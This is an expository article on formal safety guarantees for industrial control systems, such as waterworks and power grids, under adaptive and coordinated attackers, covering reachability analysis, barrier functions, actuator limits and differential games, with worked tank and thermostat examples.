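# Formal safety guarantees for control systems facing adaptive adversaries

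## Control systems, safety certificates and adversaries

A control system measures a physical process and adjusts it to keep it near a desired condition. Control systems run power grids, refineries, waterworks and railways, where an error can flood a street or wreck a turbine. Engineers therefore sometimes go beyond testing and prove mathematically that the process will stay within safe limits. Every such proof depends on assumptions, especially about how large outside disturbances can get, and engineers usually choose these assumptions with weather, wear and changing demand in mind. It is much less clear how much protection the proof offers against an attacker who has studied the assumptions and chooses disturbances to exploit any that do not hold.

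### The control loop and the equipment around it

A waterworks may need to keep the water level in a tank between two marks. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with a target, called a set point, and works out a command. An actuator, here a valve or a pump, carries out the command, the level changes, and the sensor measures it again. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that engineers program with the plant's rules. Each cycle of such a loop takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to the 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute.

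The SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition) sits one level up and lets operators monitor and command many remote sites from one control centre. Its server polls the field devices at intervals (every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's examples), displays the readings and can send new set points. The PLC on site runs the fast control loop by itself. An intruder in the SCADA server can therefore change the PLC's set points without altering its program. If an intruder rewrites that program, a proof about the original logic no longer applies.

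Two other kinds of equipment provide protection when ordinary control fails. A protection relay measures electrical quantities, such as the current on a power line, and opens a breaker when they cross a threshold. It runs its own local program and needs no instruction from the control centre. A safety instrumented system protects a whole chemical or nuclear process. It uses its own sensors, logic unit and valves to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically and electronically separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in those controls could not disable it. Some newer designs let the two exchange data.

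These measures work well against breakdowns but less well against intruders. NIST warns that the redundancy built into SCADA systems may not be enough to counter a malicious attack. Two identical servers will rarely break in the same hour by chance, but a software flaw that lets someone into one of them is usually present in the other.

### What a certificate states

A certificate is a proof that a modelled system never reaches an unsafe state, given stated starting states and inputs. Let x(t) be the state of the process at time t, meaning every quantity that its future depends on (the water level, the valve positions, any running timers). Let X₀ be the set of allowed starting states. Let W be the input set, which holds every value that the inputs outside the controller's command may take, and let Unsafe be the set of states to avoid. The certificate then has the form

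∀ x₀ ∈ X₀, ∀ w with w(s) ∈ W at all times s, ∀ t ≥ 0: x(t; x₀, w) ∉ Unsafe

This means that wherever in X₀ the process starts, and however the inputs vary within W, the state never enters the unsafe set. For the tank, X₀ might be all levels between 0.5 and 0.8 metres, W all inflows from 0 to 10 litres a second, and Unsafe all levels above 1.2 metres. Some methods prove this only up to a fixed time.

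This is a far stronger claim than a simulation can support. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Maler, 2014) explains that a simulation takes one starting state and one input signal and follows the single resulting path. Covering every case that way would take uncountably many runs, so verification tools instead compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to, all at once.

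The claim also depends on several conditions, and an attacker can target each one. The equations must describe the real plant, and the real inputs must stay inside W. The unsafe set must include everything harmful, because a proof that the tank never overflows does not rule out damage from a pump running dry. The controller in the proof must be the one that runs, and its readings and commands must arrive unaltered.

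Proofs have often failed this way in computer security. Castellanos, Maghenem and colleagues, in *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks. Researchers had proved its key exchange secure, but their model left out the step in which a device installs the key. A later attack exploited that step and did not depend on any mistake in the proof.

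### Chance, the worst case and an opponent

Engineers describe unwelcome inputs in two standard ways. They can assign probabilities to the inputs, such as a pump's failure rate or a distribution of wind speeds, and the guarantee then holds with a certain probability. Or they can specify only the set W and require safety for every input in it, however unlikely. The certificate above is of the second, worst-case kind.

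Probabilities based on random faults are a poor guide to what an attacker will do. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022) give an example in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*. A single random fault in a network of n devices hits any given device with probability 1/n, so in a large network it is unlikely to hit the one device that joins the two halves. An attacker who has studied the network will target that device. A captured device can also send a different value to each neighbour over point-to-point links, whereas a faulty device sends the same wrong value to all of them.

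The contrast is an old one in computer security. In the foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier distinguishes "Murphy's computer", which suffers random errors, from "Satan's computer", where an intelligent opponent makes things fail at the worst time. The second phrase comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which is about cryptographic protocols. These protocols involve only two to five messages, yet people kept finding bugs in well-known ones years after they were published.

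Worst-case certificates hold up much better because they cover every signal in W, including the one the cleverest attacker would pick. An attacker may watch the plant and change plans from minute to minute, but the plant still receives one signal, and the proof covers that signal if it stays within W. Maler mentions as a drawback that set-based models let the input swing between its extremes at any frequency. No real disturbance behaves like that, so the analysis can be too pessimistic. That pessimism seems much more reasonable when an attacker controls the input.

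The safety guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the attacker staying within W, and researchers disagree about whether this can be assumed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, reject the assumption. They argue that robust control, which deals with bounded disturbances, is meant for natural disturbances, and that hostile ones "cannot be assumed bounded". They limit only the number of sensors and actuators under attack, and allow the false values to be arbitrary.

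Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, put a bound on the attacker, who in their model adds false data to the control signal. They write the input set as W = αW̄, a fixed shape W̄ scaled by a number α, and look for values of α so large that no controller can keep the state within its limits. Past that point, the operator may detect the attack and still have no command that keeps the plant safe. For example, if the tank's pump can remove 10 litres a second and an attacker can let in 12, the tank will eventually overflow, however good the program is.

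These two positions seem to suit different targets, depending on the attacker's control authority, meaning which inputs they can set and how far they can move them. A valve cannot open further than fully open, so for actuators it is reasonable to assume a limit on the size of a false command. A false sensor reading is a number in a message, with no physical limit on its size, so for sensors it is safer to assume only a limit on how many give false readings.

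### Adaptive and coordinated attackers

An adaptive adversary chooses actions after observing the system and its defences. Suppose an intruder at the waterworks reads the maintenance schedule, sees that the backup pump will be out of service on Tuesday, and attacks that day. A certificate that allows for the loss of the backup pump still holds. A risk estimate that multiplied the small chance of an outage by the small chance of trouble on the same day is no longer valid, because the intruder has made the two coincide.

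A coordinated attack acts on several devices or sites for a single purpose. For example, an attacker might open breakers at a number of substations within the same hour, much as attackers did to Ukrainian electricity distributors in 2015. Whether a certificate covers such an attack depends on the shape of W. A proof that allows any one device to misbehave while the rest work normally does not cover two misbehaving together, even if each stays within its own limits.

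Defenders may also be slow to notice an attack. According to *From Control System Security Indices to Attack Identifiability* (2016), classical fault diagnosis typically deals with independent faults and does not consider coordinated attacks or attacks disguised as ordinary faults and disturbances. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience in computer-controlled physical systems, similarly reports that tampering inside a device's built-in software often has precise, intermittent effects that are hard for purely statistical detectors to distinguish from natural disturbances.

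### A thermostat as a hybrid system

Most plants combine gradual physical change with abrupt switching. For example, water rises gradually while the pump that moves it is either on or off. A hybrid system models both, with differential equations for the continuous part and rules for when the system jumps from one mode to another. Power grids have many such jumps. Odunlami, Netto and Susuki (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems modeling of power systems*, list load shedding (cutting off some customers when frequency drops), transformers that change their settings in steps, and inverters that switch operating mode during a fault. They warn that purely continuous models, which smooth over these jumps, can lead to wrong conclusions about stability and protection.

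The standard small example is a thermostat, and Castellanos and colleagues work through it. The state has a continuous part, the room temperature T, and a discrete part q, which is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. Say the room settles at 10 °C without heating, and the heater can raise that by 20 degrees. In suitable units of time,

dT/dt = 10 + 20q − T

The controller switches the heater on at 18 °C and off at 22 °C. We can prove that a room which starts between these temperatures stays between them by using the function B(T) = (T − 18)(T − 22), which is negative inside the band and positive outside it. B is a barrier function, meaning that its sign separates safe states from unsafe ones and the system's motion cannot carry it across zero from the safe side. At 22 °C the heater goes off and the rate of change is 10 − 22 = −12, so the room cools. At 18 °C the heater comes on and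 the rate is 10 + 20 − 18 = +12, so the room warms. Switching changes q but not T, so B never jumps, and the room stays within the band for all time.

If an attacker controls the heater, the equation stays the same except that q is replaced by u, which the attacker can set to 0 or 1 at will. If the heater is left on, the room warms towards 30 °C, and if it is left off, the room cools towards 10 °C. Either way, the temperature leaves the band. The proof's physics and arithmetic were correct, but its assumption that the thermostat controls the heater no longer holds.

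A room that starts between 10 and 30 °C still stays in that range whatever the attacker does, because the rate of change is 20u − 20 at 30 °C, which is never positive, and 20u at 10 °C, which is never negative. If harm begins only at 40 °C, the size of the heater guarantees safety against every possible sequence of commands. Castellanos and colleagues call this kind of property uniform safety: the state avoids the unsafe set for every attack signal in a given set, with no guess about the attacker's tactics. However, the guaranteed range is five times as wide as the one the thermostat normally keeps, and the guarantee still relies on the model of the room.

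### What different kinds of evidence can show

Only a theorem can provide evidence about attacks that nobody has tried. In another of their examples, Castellanos and colleagues redesign the speed control of a small robotic vehicle so that it stays within radio range of its operator even when an attacker controls the steering. The vehicle stays in range in all three attacks they simulate, and the proof covers all other attacks on the steering. However, modelling one water treatment testbed and proving results about it took the team several months. They think such proofs are feasible for plants with roughly 20 to 50 sensors and actuators, but say that current tools do not scale to systems with hundreds or thousands of actuators, such as a power grid. A proof also cannot show that its model matches the real plant.

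Experiments on real equipment are needed because they can reveal a delay or an interlock that the equations left out. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim that the plant is safe, but failed attacks prove much less, because the next attacker may try something different. A testbed is also smaller and simpler than the plants it represents.

Industry rules are another kind of evidence. The N-1 criterion, for instance, requires a grid to survive the loss of any single major component. Such a rule shows what engineers have agreed to guard against. Long operation under it gives some reason to trust it against storms and worn-out parts, but little reason to trust it against someone who deliberately disables three components.

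Incident reports show what attackers have done to real plants, so they can prove that a kind of attack is possible, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. *Schneider on Security* notes that there is no authoritative data on successful attacks and their impact, and that some victims are unable to reveal what happened. Attacks that failed unnoticed, or that operators mistook for equipment faults, are even less likely to be on record.

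## Reachability analysis: proofs for inputs within a bound

Reachability analysis proves a certificate by computing, at each time step, a set that contains every state the process could have reached under any allowed input. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the certificate holds. The guarantee covers only the allowed inputs. Recent proofs about power grids use input sets that describe forecast errors and uncertain loads, but an intruder who controls generators or breakers can produce inputs well outside those sets.

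### Following a set of states

Suppose a tank should stay at a target level, and let x be its deviation from that level in centimetres. Every minute the drain and the controller together remove a tenth of the deviation, while outside flows add a disturbance w of at most 1 cm in either direction. The deviation a minute later, written x⁺, is then

x⁺ = 0.9x + w, with |w| ≤ 1

and harm begins if the level strays more than 12 cm from the target.

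An interval is the simplest way to represent a set of states. If the tank starts exactly on target, the set is the single point 0. Multiplying by 0.9 leaves it at 0, and adding every possible w widens it to [−1, 1]. A minute later, the dynamics shrink that interval to [−0.9, 0.9] and the disturbance widens it to [−1.9, 1.9]. Each step turns a half-width r into 0.9r + 1, so after k minutes the half-width is 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which approaches 10 but never exceeds it. The interval [−10, 10] also maps onto itself, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, so a tank that starts anywhere inside it stays inside forever. Since 10 is less than 12, the interval does not reach the unsafe set, and the tank is safe for all time.

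A real plant can have dozens or hundreds of state variables, which makes the shape used to represent the reachable set important. Using one interval per variable gives a box, which takes little memory but fits the set badly when the process oscillates. An oscillation rotates the set in the plane of two variables. An upright box around a square rotated by 45 degrees has sides 41% longer than the square's, and this excess compounds if the tool draws a new box after every rotation.

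Many tools therefore use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, …, gₚ, called generators, and it contains every point of the form

c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ, with each βᵢ between −1 and 1

In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Linear dynamics with matrix A map the centre c to Ac and each generator gᵢ to Agᵢ exactly. Adding an input set that is also a zonotope appends its generators to the list. The list grows with every step, so the tool occasionally replaces it with a shorter one that describes a slightly larger zonotope.

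Nonlinear dynamics require a further enlargement. The tool approximates the equations with a linear model around the centre of the current set, bounds the model's error over that set, and treats the error as another disturbance. Because of these enlargements, the computed set is an over-approximation, which contains every state the plant can reach and possibly some it cannot. If this set does not overlap the unsafe region, the model of the plant cannot enter that region. If they overlap, the plant may be unsafe or the set may just be too loose, and the engineer has to try again with a tighter shape or shorter steps. A barrier function, which Castellanos and colleagues use for plants under attack, can give the same kind of guarantee without computing the sets.

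### Why watching the plant does not help within the bound

The interval calculation added every number between −1 and 1 at every step, so it already covers an attacker who controls w and chooses each value after looking at the level. Any certificate of this kind covers adaptive attackers for the same reason. An adaptive attacker follows some rule π that picks the next input from everything observed so far, wₖ = π(x₀, …, xₖ). For a given starting state and controller, the rule produces one sequence w₀, w₁, w₂, …, and the certificate covers it because it holds for all sequences in W. If wind also acts on the plant and the attacker reacts to gusts, the engineer includes both the wind and the attack in W as a single combined signal.

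Letting an attacker observe the system does not make the worst case worse. If there is no other disturbance, an attacker who knows the model and the starting state can calculate in advance the sequence of inputs that an observing attacker would choose.

This assumes that the controller follows a rule included in the model. The rule may respond to measurements, as the tank's does. But if an attacker rewrites the rule, the 0.9 in the equation changes and the interval calculation no longer describes the tank. If the designers are still free to choose the rule, the problem becomes a game between controller and attacker.

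Now give the tank a second inlet that an attacker can also use to move the level by up to 1 cm a minute:

x⁺ = 0.9x + w₁ + w₂, with |w₁| ≤ 1 and |w₂| ≤ 1

If the two channels act in unison, their combined push is 2 and the level can approach 20 cm. Starting from the target, it can pass the 12 cm limit in the ninth minute. Neither channel has exceeded its own limit, and the one-channel proof still holds for a tank with one channel. To certify the tank with both channels, the engineer would have to limit each to 0.6.

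A statistical analysis of the same tank gives a very different impression. Suppose the engineer treats w₁ and w₂ as independent random noise, with a fresh value each minute and every value between −1 and 1 equally likely. Each then has a variance of 1/3. The variance of the level, σ², settles where one more step leaves it unchanged:

σ² = 0.81σ² + 2/3

This gives σ² ≈ 3.51, or a standard deviation of about 1.87 cm, so the 12 cm limit is more than six standard deviations away. If the level followed a normal distribution, the chance of it being outside the limit in any given minute would be about one in seven billion. Both calculations use the same tank and the same range of inputs, but their results differ because random inputs mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose inputs that add up.

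Collecting more data on w₁ and w₂ would not fix the estimate, because the data describe the inputs before anyone was choosing them. Allowing for coordination between the channels would not fix it either. If both channels always received the same random push, redrawn each minute, the standard deviation would rise only to 2.65 cm. If the channels were unrelated but each kept its first random value permanently, the standard deviation would be 8.16 cm, and the limit would be about one and a half standard deviations away. In this tank, assuming that the disturbances change each minute makes the limit look much more remote than assuming that the two channels are unrelated does.

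### Grid proofs published in 2026

Power engineers describe a grid as a network of buses, the points where lines, generators and loads meet, and test new methods on standard published networks. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) traces the history of reachability analysis on these networks. Althoff and Krogh developed an algorithm for the equations of a grid and applied it to a 14-bus network. By 2014 Althoff had verified a 30-bus network, including its voltage limits, without simplifying the model. These studies and their successors looked at grids with no real-time safety filter.

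The June 2026 paper adds such a filter, which corrects a controller's commands when they risk breaching a limit, and aims to verify the grid with the filter in place. In July, *Reachability Analysis for Power Systems with Heterogeneous Resources via Jordan Transformation* (Ajeyemi, Colot et al., 2026) presented a much faster method and tested it on a version of the 39-bus New England network in which inverters replace half of the generators. Inverters are the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid.

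| Study and network | Model | Inputs in the test | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albustami and colleagues, two areas, 4 generators | Nonlinear, without switching | A planned 2% rise in load, with an error of up to 1% | 1.5 s | Voltages stay at least 1.3 percentage points inside a band of ±5% |
| Albustami and colleagues, 39 buses, 10 generators | Nonlinear, without switching | A planned 2% rise in load, with an error of up to 1% | 2.5 s | Frequencies stay at least 0.4 Hz inside a band of ±0.5 Hz |
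| Ajeyemi and colleagues, 39 buses, 5 generators and 5 inverters | Simplified and linear | Sudden load changes at two buses, each known to within 10% | 6 s | The computed sets contain 30 detailed simulations, except for about 0.1 s at one bus |

The filter in the June paper uses a control barrier function h, which in this case is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. For a voltage v with limits v_min and v_max, it is h = (v − v_min)(v_max − v). In the simplest version, the filter lets through only commands that satisfy

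dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge h may fall quickly, near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the ordinary controller's own command. If no command within the equipment's limits meets it, the filter settles for a compromise that keeps the violation small, and the guarantee lapses.

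This is harder for grids because a command to a generator affects voltage or frequency only through a chain of other devices. Albustami and colleagues have to differentiate h three times for frequency, and four or five times for voltage, before the command appears in the formula. Each differentiation also introduces another derivative of the disturbance. The theory therefore requires loads that change smoothly, with bounds on their derivatives up to the same order.

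A breaker that opens cuts off load or generation at once, and no such bound applies to it. The theory also excludes equipment that hits a hard stop and controllers that ignore small errors. The paper simulates one switching event, the loss of a generator, by joining two smooth stretches, but it gives no certificate for it. This gap is serious for a defender because opening breakers is one of the most direct ways an intruder can disrupt a grid. Switching itself can also cause problems. Odunlami and colleagues cite capacitor banks, which operators switch on in blocks to support voltage and which can set off oscillations. They also report that models with explicit switching estimate a system's state 10 to 100 times more accurately than models that smooth over the jumps.

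Even for smooth loads, bounds on the derivatives were a poor description of what can happen. In the two-area voltage test, a load that kept the largest allowed fourth derivative for 1.5 seconds would grow to about 4,000 times its normal size. Albustami and colleagues therefore verified a much smaller set, a planned change in load with a forecast error of up to 1%. They explain that utilities assess their margins this way, "rather than against adversarial top derivative walks". By the argument above, the proof covers an attacker who stays within that 1% as fully as it covers a forecasting error, but an attacker who can switch a large load has no reason to stay within it.

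The certificates have other limits. They last for 1.5 and 2.5 seconds, so they do not cover an attacker who waits three seconds. The 39-bus certificate covers frequency but not voltage, and in the standard data two of that network's generator buses start below the voltage band. The team checked one of the theory's conditions only at 30 sampled points near the normal operating state, but did not prove it for the whole region.

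Where the filter may need to act, the reachability tool allows for any command within the filter's permitted range instead of modeling the filter's decisions. A certificate obtained this way would therefore still hold if an intruder took over the filter's output, provided that something the intruder could not control enforced the range.

The filter helped in simulations of harder cases, where it had too little control authority for a guarantee. With a 15% rise in load on the 39-bus network, it cut the worst voltage violation by more than 80% but could not remove it. With a 20% rise, the grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter but survived the full 3.8-second simulation with it, although voltages still left the safe band. These improvements are useful, but they were shown only for particular load changes, not proved for a whole set.

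Large networks are also hard to verify. Verifying 2.5 seconds of the 39-bus network took about 8 minutes, and for a 140-bus network the preparatory algebra did not finish in a practical amount of time. The filter averages under 20 milliseconds per step, which is fast enough for live use, but its slowest step took 87 milliseconds.

Ajeyemi and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using a simpler model of the grid. The model is linear, treats voltage magnitudes as constant and ignores line losses, so it can bound frequencies and power flows but not voltages. They split the motion into parts that oscillate and parts that do not, and use a disc for each oscillating part and intervals for the rest. A disc keeps its shape when it turns, so it avoids the problem with boxes. If the oscillation dies away at rate a and the inputs can push with strength at most r, the radius of the disc settles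 at r/a. The tank's bound has the same form, with a largest push of 1 divided by a decay rate of 0.1.

The whole calculation takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 384 seconds for 30 detailed simulations. At that speed an operator could recompute the sets continually from the latest measurements, if the measurements are genuine.

The method's basic version covers inputs that vary in any way within their intervals. A tighter version assumes that each input jumps once and then stays constant, as the sudden load changes in the tests do. The full algorithm keeps only the states that both versions allow. An attacker who keeps changing a load after the first jump violates the tighter version's assumption, so only the basic version's looser sets remain valid.

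In the detailed simulation, the frequency at one inverter fell outside the computed set for about a tenth of a second after the disturbance, because the simplified model leaves out the fast circuit that keeps the inverter in step with the grid. The team expected this, but it appeared in a sample of only 30 random load changes, and an attacker would look for the inputs that make the mismatch between the two models as large as possible.

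### How large a bound a grid can tolerate

*Cyber Attack in a Two-Area Power System* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Vrakopoulou and colleagues, 2010) tests the size of the bound for an attack on automatic generation control (AGC), the loop that adjusts generators remotely to hold grid frequency and the scheduled exchange of power between areas. AGC is one of the few loops that run through the SCADA system without an operator. The model has two equal areas joined by one line. The attacker has replaced the AGC signal in one area with their own, up to some limit in megawatts. The grid counts as safe while both frequencies stay within 1.5 Hz of normal and the line carries at most 70% of its maximum.

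For each limit the team computed the set of starting states from which no permitted signal leads to danger:

{x : for all signals u within the limit and all times τ, the state at τ is safe}

With only four state variables, they could compute this set directly on a grid of points instead of enclosing it in a simpler shape. Apart from numerical error, the power grid stays safe from any state inside the set whatever the attacker sends, while for any state outside it some harmful signal exists. Ajeyemi and colleagues note that this technique requires too much computation for large networks, which is one reason studies of larger power grids settle for looser results that cover only one of these two cases.

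The normal operating point stayed safe when the attacker's signal could reach 100 MW, but not when it could reach 200 MW or more. The AGC signal in the model ranges from −350 MW to 350 MW. A certificate for 100 MW would therefore be mathematically correct but of little practical use, because the equipment would not limit an intruder to 100 MW.

In the model, the attacker knows the full state of the grid, but Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues say that a real attacker might not. This probably matters less than it seems, since an attacker who knows the model and the starting state does not need to observe the grid during the attack. Other assumptions favour the defender. Customers' demand stays constant during the attack, and the attacker controls the signal in only one of the two areas. If demand jumped at the wrong moment, or both areas were under attack, the limit the grid can tolerate could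 be lower.

### Limiting the range of the actuators

If a plant is safe for small inputs but unsafe for the full range its equipment allows, engineers can restrict the equipment. *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation* (Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues, 2017) and *DARIA* (Giraldo, Kafash and colleagues, 2020) work out how much restriction is needed. In a simple example from *DARIA*, an attacker can overflow a tank through a valve that passes up to 470 litres a second, but not through one that passes up to 330, so fitting the smaller valve makes the tank safe.

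This defence works wherever the attacker enters the system. A false sensor reading does harm only by causing the controller to send a wrong command, and the actuator can carry out that command only within its range. The proof requires no assumptions about the sensors or the controller's program. It covers every sequence of values that the chosen actuators can produce, however long the attack lasts.

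To find safe limits for several actuators at once, both teams enclose the reachable states in an ellipsoid. They look for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape, and a number a between 0 and 1 such that at every step

V(x⁺) ≤ aV(x) + (1 − a)(u₁²/γ₁ + … + uₘ²/γₘ)

Here u₁ to uₘ are the inputs to the m actuators, and γᵢ is the square of actuator i's limit. While the inputs stay within their limits, each fraction is at most 1, so the sum is at most m. The right-hand side is then a weighted average of V(x) and a number no greater than m. If V starts at zero, it never exceeds m, so the state stays inside the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ m. A standard optimisation program finds the smallest such ellipsoid for the existing limits. Another searches for the loosest new limits whose ellipsoid contains no dangerous states.

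*DARIA* applies this to a well-known laboratory process with two pumps and four linked tanks, each 20 cm high. Each pump originally accepts any setting from 0 to 12 volts, and an attacker can make a tank overflow. The computed limits keep each pump within about 1.5 volts of its normal setting, which leaves roughly a quarter of the original range. Within those limits, no sequence of commands can overflow a tank in the model.

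The same paper shows why surviving a few test attacks does not prove that a system is safe. Four trucks drive 2 metres apart, and the attacker controls the acceleration of two of them. With a limit of 4 m/s², a simple attack makes the trucks collide within two seconds. When Giraldo and colleagues lowered the limit to 2.3 m/s², that attack failed, and a tester might have declared the convoy safe. A systematic search then found a sequence of commands within that limit that still caused a crash. Proving the convoy safe required a limit of 1.58 m/s².

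Tighter actuator limits also make the plant respond more slowly. In the tank example, suppose that the drain alone removes the tenth of the deviation each minute, and that w₁ and w₂ are two pumps. Cutting each pump's limit from 1 to 0.6 lowers the worst case from 20 cm to 12 cm, but an operator who wants to raise the level by 6 cm then needs seven minutes instead of four. Kafash and colleagues had to cut limits further for a convoy of three vehicles only 1 metre apart. To rule out crashes, they reduced the accelerations that the vehicles' shared control system could command from about 1 m/s² to about 0.2 m/s², and the convoy took longer to settle at its intended speed. Giraldo and colleagues say that the more "sluggish" response was not a problem in their two examples, but that it could rule the method out for systems that must react fast.

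They also consider applying the tighter limits only after a detector raises an alarm, or only when the plant gets close to danger. Either approach would avoid restricting normal operation, but an attacker may be able to reach the logic that changes the limits. A smaller valve doesn't have this weakness, but a software limit protects the plant only as long as nobody can rewrite the software.

The guarantee also depends on a linear model, which is accurate only near the plant's normal operating point, whereas overflow happens far from it. Water drains from a tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its depth, and a linear model overstates this drainage at high levels. If a tank normally settles at 12 cm and its inflow rises by a third, the linear model predicts a level of 20 cm, but the square-root law gives 21.3 cm. The linear model therefore underestimates the risk of overflow, and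 the proof does not account for this error.

Some plants cannot use this defence. Kafash and colleagues point out that if a process runs away without correction, its reachable set is unbounded however tight the limits are, because even a small initial push keeps growing. Such a plant needs strong actuators to stay stable. *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (2019) adds that the more unstable the process and the narrower its target range, the smaller the share of the actuators' range an attacker needs to defeat every possible controller.

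## Games between a controller and its attackers

Designers who can still choose the control rule can ask whether any rule would keep the plant safe from an attacker who responds to it. This is a game in which both sides choose their actions as events unfold, so the result can depend on who moves first and what each side can see.

### One controller and two attackers

Let x be the deviation of some quantity, such as a water level, from its target, in suitable units. A controller pushes it with u, and two attackers push it with d₁ and d₂:

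x′ = u + d₁ + d₂, with |u| ≤ 1, |d₁| ≤ 0.6 and |d₂| ≤ 0.6

Here x′ is the change in x per second, and the plant is safe while |x| ≤ 1.

The controller can keep x between −1 and 1 against either attacker alone. When x gets close to 1, the controller sets u = −1, and since one attacker can add at most 0.6, x falls by at least 0.4 per second. Near −1, it sets u = 1, and x rises by at least 0.4 per second.

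If both attackers push upwards at full strength, x′ = u + 1.2. Even with u = −1, x rises by 0.2 per second, so starting from 0 it reaches the limit within 5 seconds and then leaves the safe set. No control rule can prevent this, because x rises at least this fast for every possible choice of u. As with the tank's two inlets, proving safety against each attacker separately does not prove safety against both together.

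A player's winning region, the set of states from which it can reach its goal whatever the other side does, can depend on how long the game lasts. In this example, the controller's region against one attacker is the whole safe band. Against both, it shrinks by 0.2 at each end for every second the game lasts. If the game lasts 2 seconds, the controller wins from any x strictly between −0.6 and 0.6. If it lasts longer than 5 seconds, the controller cannot win from anywhere.

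A defender may still be able to use the delay. Suppose an independent relay disconnects one of the attackers' devices within 3 seconds. If x starts at 0 and the controller opposes the drift, x moves by at most about 0.6 before the disconnection, and the controller is then strong enough to bring it back.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The winning region is rarely so easy to find in larger systems. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) computes it by solving a differential equation. This approach builds on Rufus Isaacs's study of pursuit and evasion as games played in continuous time, now called differential games.

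They first replace the yes-or-no question of safety with a number. Let g(x) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. In the example, if reaching a limit counts as a loss, we can use g(x) = 1 − |x|, the distance to the nearest limit. Now let the game start from x at a negative time t and run up to time 0. Let v(x, t) be the smallest value g takes during the game when the controller plays optimally to make that value large and the attacker plays optimally to make it small. The controller wins from x if v(x, t) is positive.

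Write the motion as x′ = f(x, a, b), where a is the controller's input and b combines the inputs of all the attackers. Then v satisfies

∂v/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇v)} = 0, with v(x, 0) = g(x)

H(x, p) = max over a of min over b of p · f(x, a, b)

The gradient ∇v points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest, so ∇v · f is the rate at which the motion changes the margin. H is this rate when the controller picks a to make it as large as possible and the attacker picks b to make it as small as possible. The minimum with 0 prevents the margin from recovering once the plant has lost it. Without this term, a controller that steered through the unsafe states and left them before time ran out would count as the winner.

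In the example, the controller contributes |p| to H and each attacker takes away 0.6|p|. With one attacker, H = 0.4|p|, which is never negative, so v does not change with time and the safe band stays safe. With two, H = −0.2|p|. If τ = −t is the time left to play, the solution is

v = 1 − |x| − 0.2τ

This is positive when |x| < 1 − 0.2τ, which is the shrinking region found above. The solution has a kink at x = 0, so it has no derivative there. Mathematicians handle such points with a generalised solution called a viscosity solution.

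Mitchell and colleagues tested their method on two aircraft, one treated as a pursuer and the other as an evader. Three variables describe the pursuer's position and heading relative to the evader, and the unsafe set contains every state where the two are too close. Because this game has a known exact solution, they could compare their result with about 240,000 points on the true boundary. The average error was less than 3% of the computational grid spacing, and the largest was about one grid cell. They then ran about 1,600 examples using air traffic data from northern California and Nevada. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms.

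These results support using the method as a warning system, but they are not quite a certificate of safety. The numerical scheme is designed to be accurate, but its error can go in either direction, so it may label a state just inside the unsafe region as safe. An engineer who needs a strict guarantee has to add a margin for this error.

### What each side can see

The equation gives the attacker a small advantage. Mitchell and colleagues let the attacker use a non-anticipative strategy, which can respond to the controller's past and present moves but not its future ones. Formally, if two control signals agree up to time s, the attacker's responses to them must also agree up to time s.

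If both sides had to fix their whole plans in advance, the model would exclude any controller that reacts to measurements. An attacker that could see the controller's entire future signal would be unrealistically strong. Letting each side see only the current state would match real controllers best, but it is harder to turn into an equation. The model instead approximates this case with a non-anticipative attacker, which cannot see the controller's future signal. This attacker knows at least as much as one that sees only the state, so the approximation can make the unsafe region too large but never too small.

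The advantage of seeing the controller's current move disappears when Isaacs' condition holds. This condition requires that for every state x and every vector p

max over a of min over b of p · f(x, a, b) = min over b of max over a of p · f(x, a, b)

The attacker chooses last on the left side, and the controller chooses last on the right. *A Differential Game with Symmetric Incomplete Information on Probabilistic Initial Condition* (2025) notes that researchers often assume this condition when they prove that a game has a single value, one that does not depend on the order of moves. The two-attacker game satisfies the condition because the inputs add up, so the best push against the controller is the same whatever the controller is doing. Carnegie Mellon University's Intent Lab calls such dynamics separable and explains that the controller then loses nothing by reacting only to the state.

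The condition fails for x′ = ab if each side can choose only −1 or +1, so the side that chooses last wins. An attacker who sees a can always choose b so that x moves outwards at 1 unit per second, and can drive it from 0 to the limit in 1 second. If the controller sees b first, it can always push x back towards 0.

A game can regain a single value if the sides choose their moves at random. Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs' condition* for a class of games in which the sides make random choices over shorter and shorter time steps. In the small example, if both sides toss a fair coin at each step, the outward and inward moves tend to cancel, and x moves less and less as the steps get shorter. However, a controller that relies on coin tosses has only a probabilistic guarantee, and it loses that guarantee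 if the attacker can read the result of a toss before responding.

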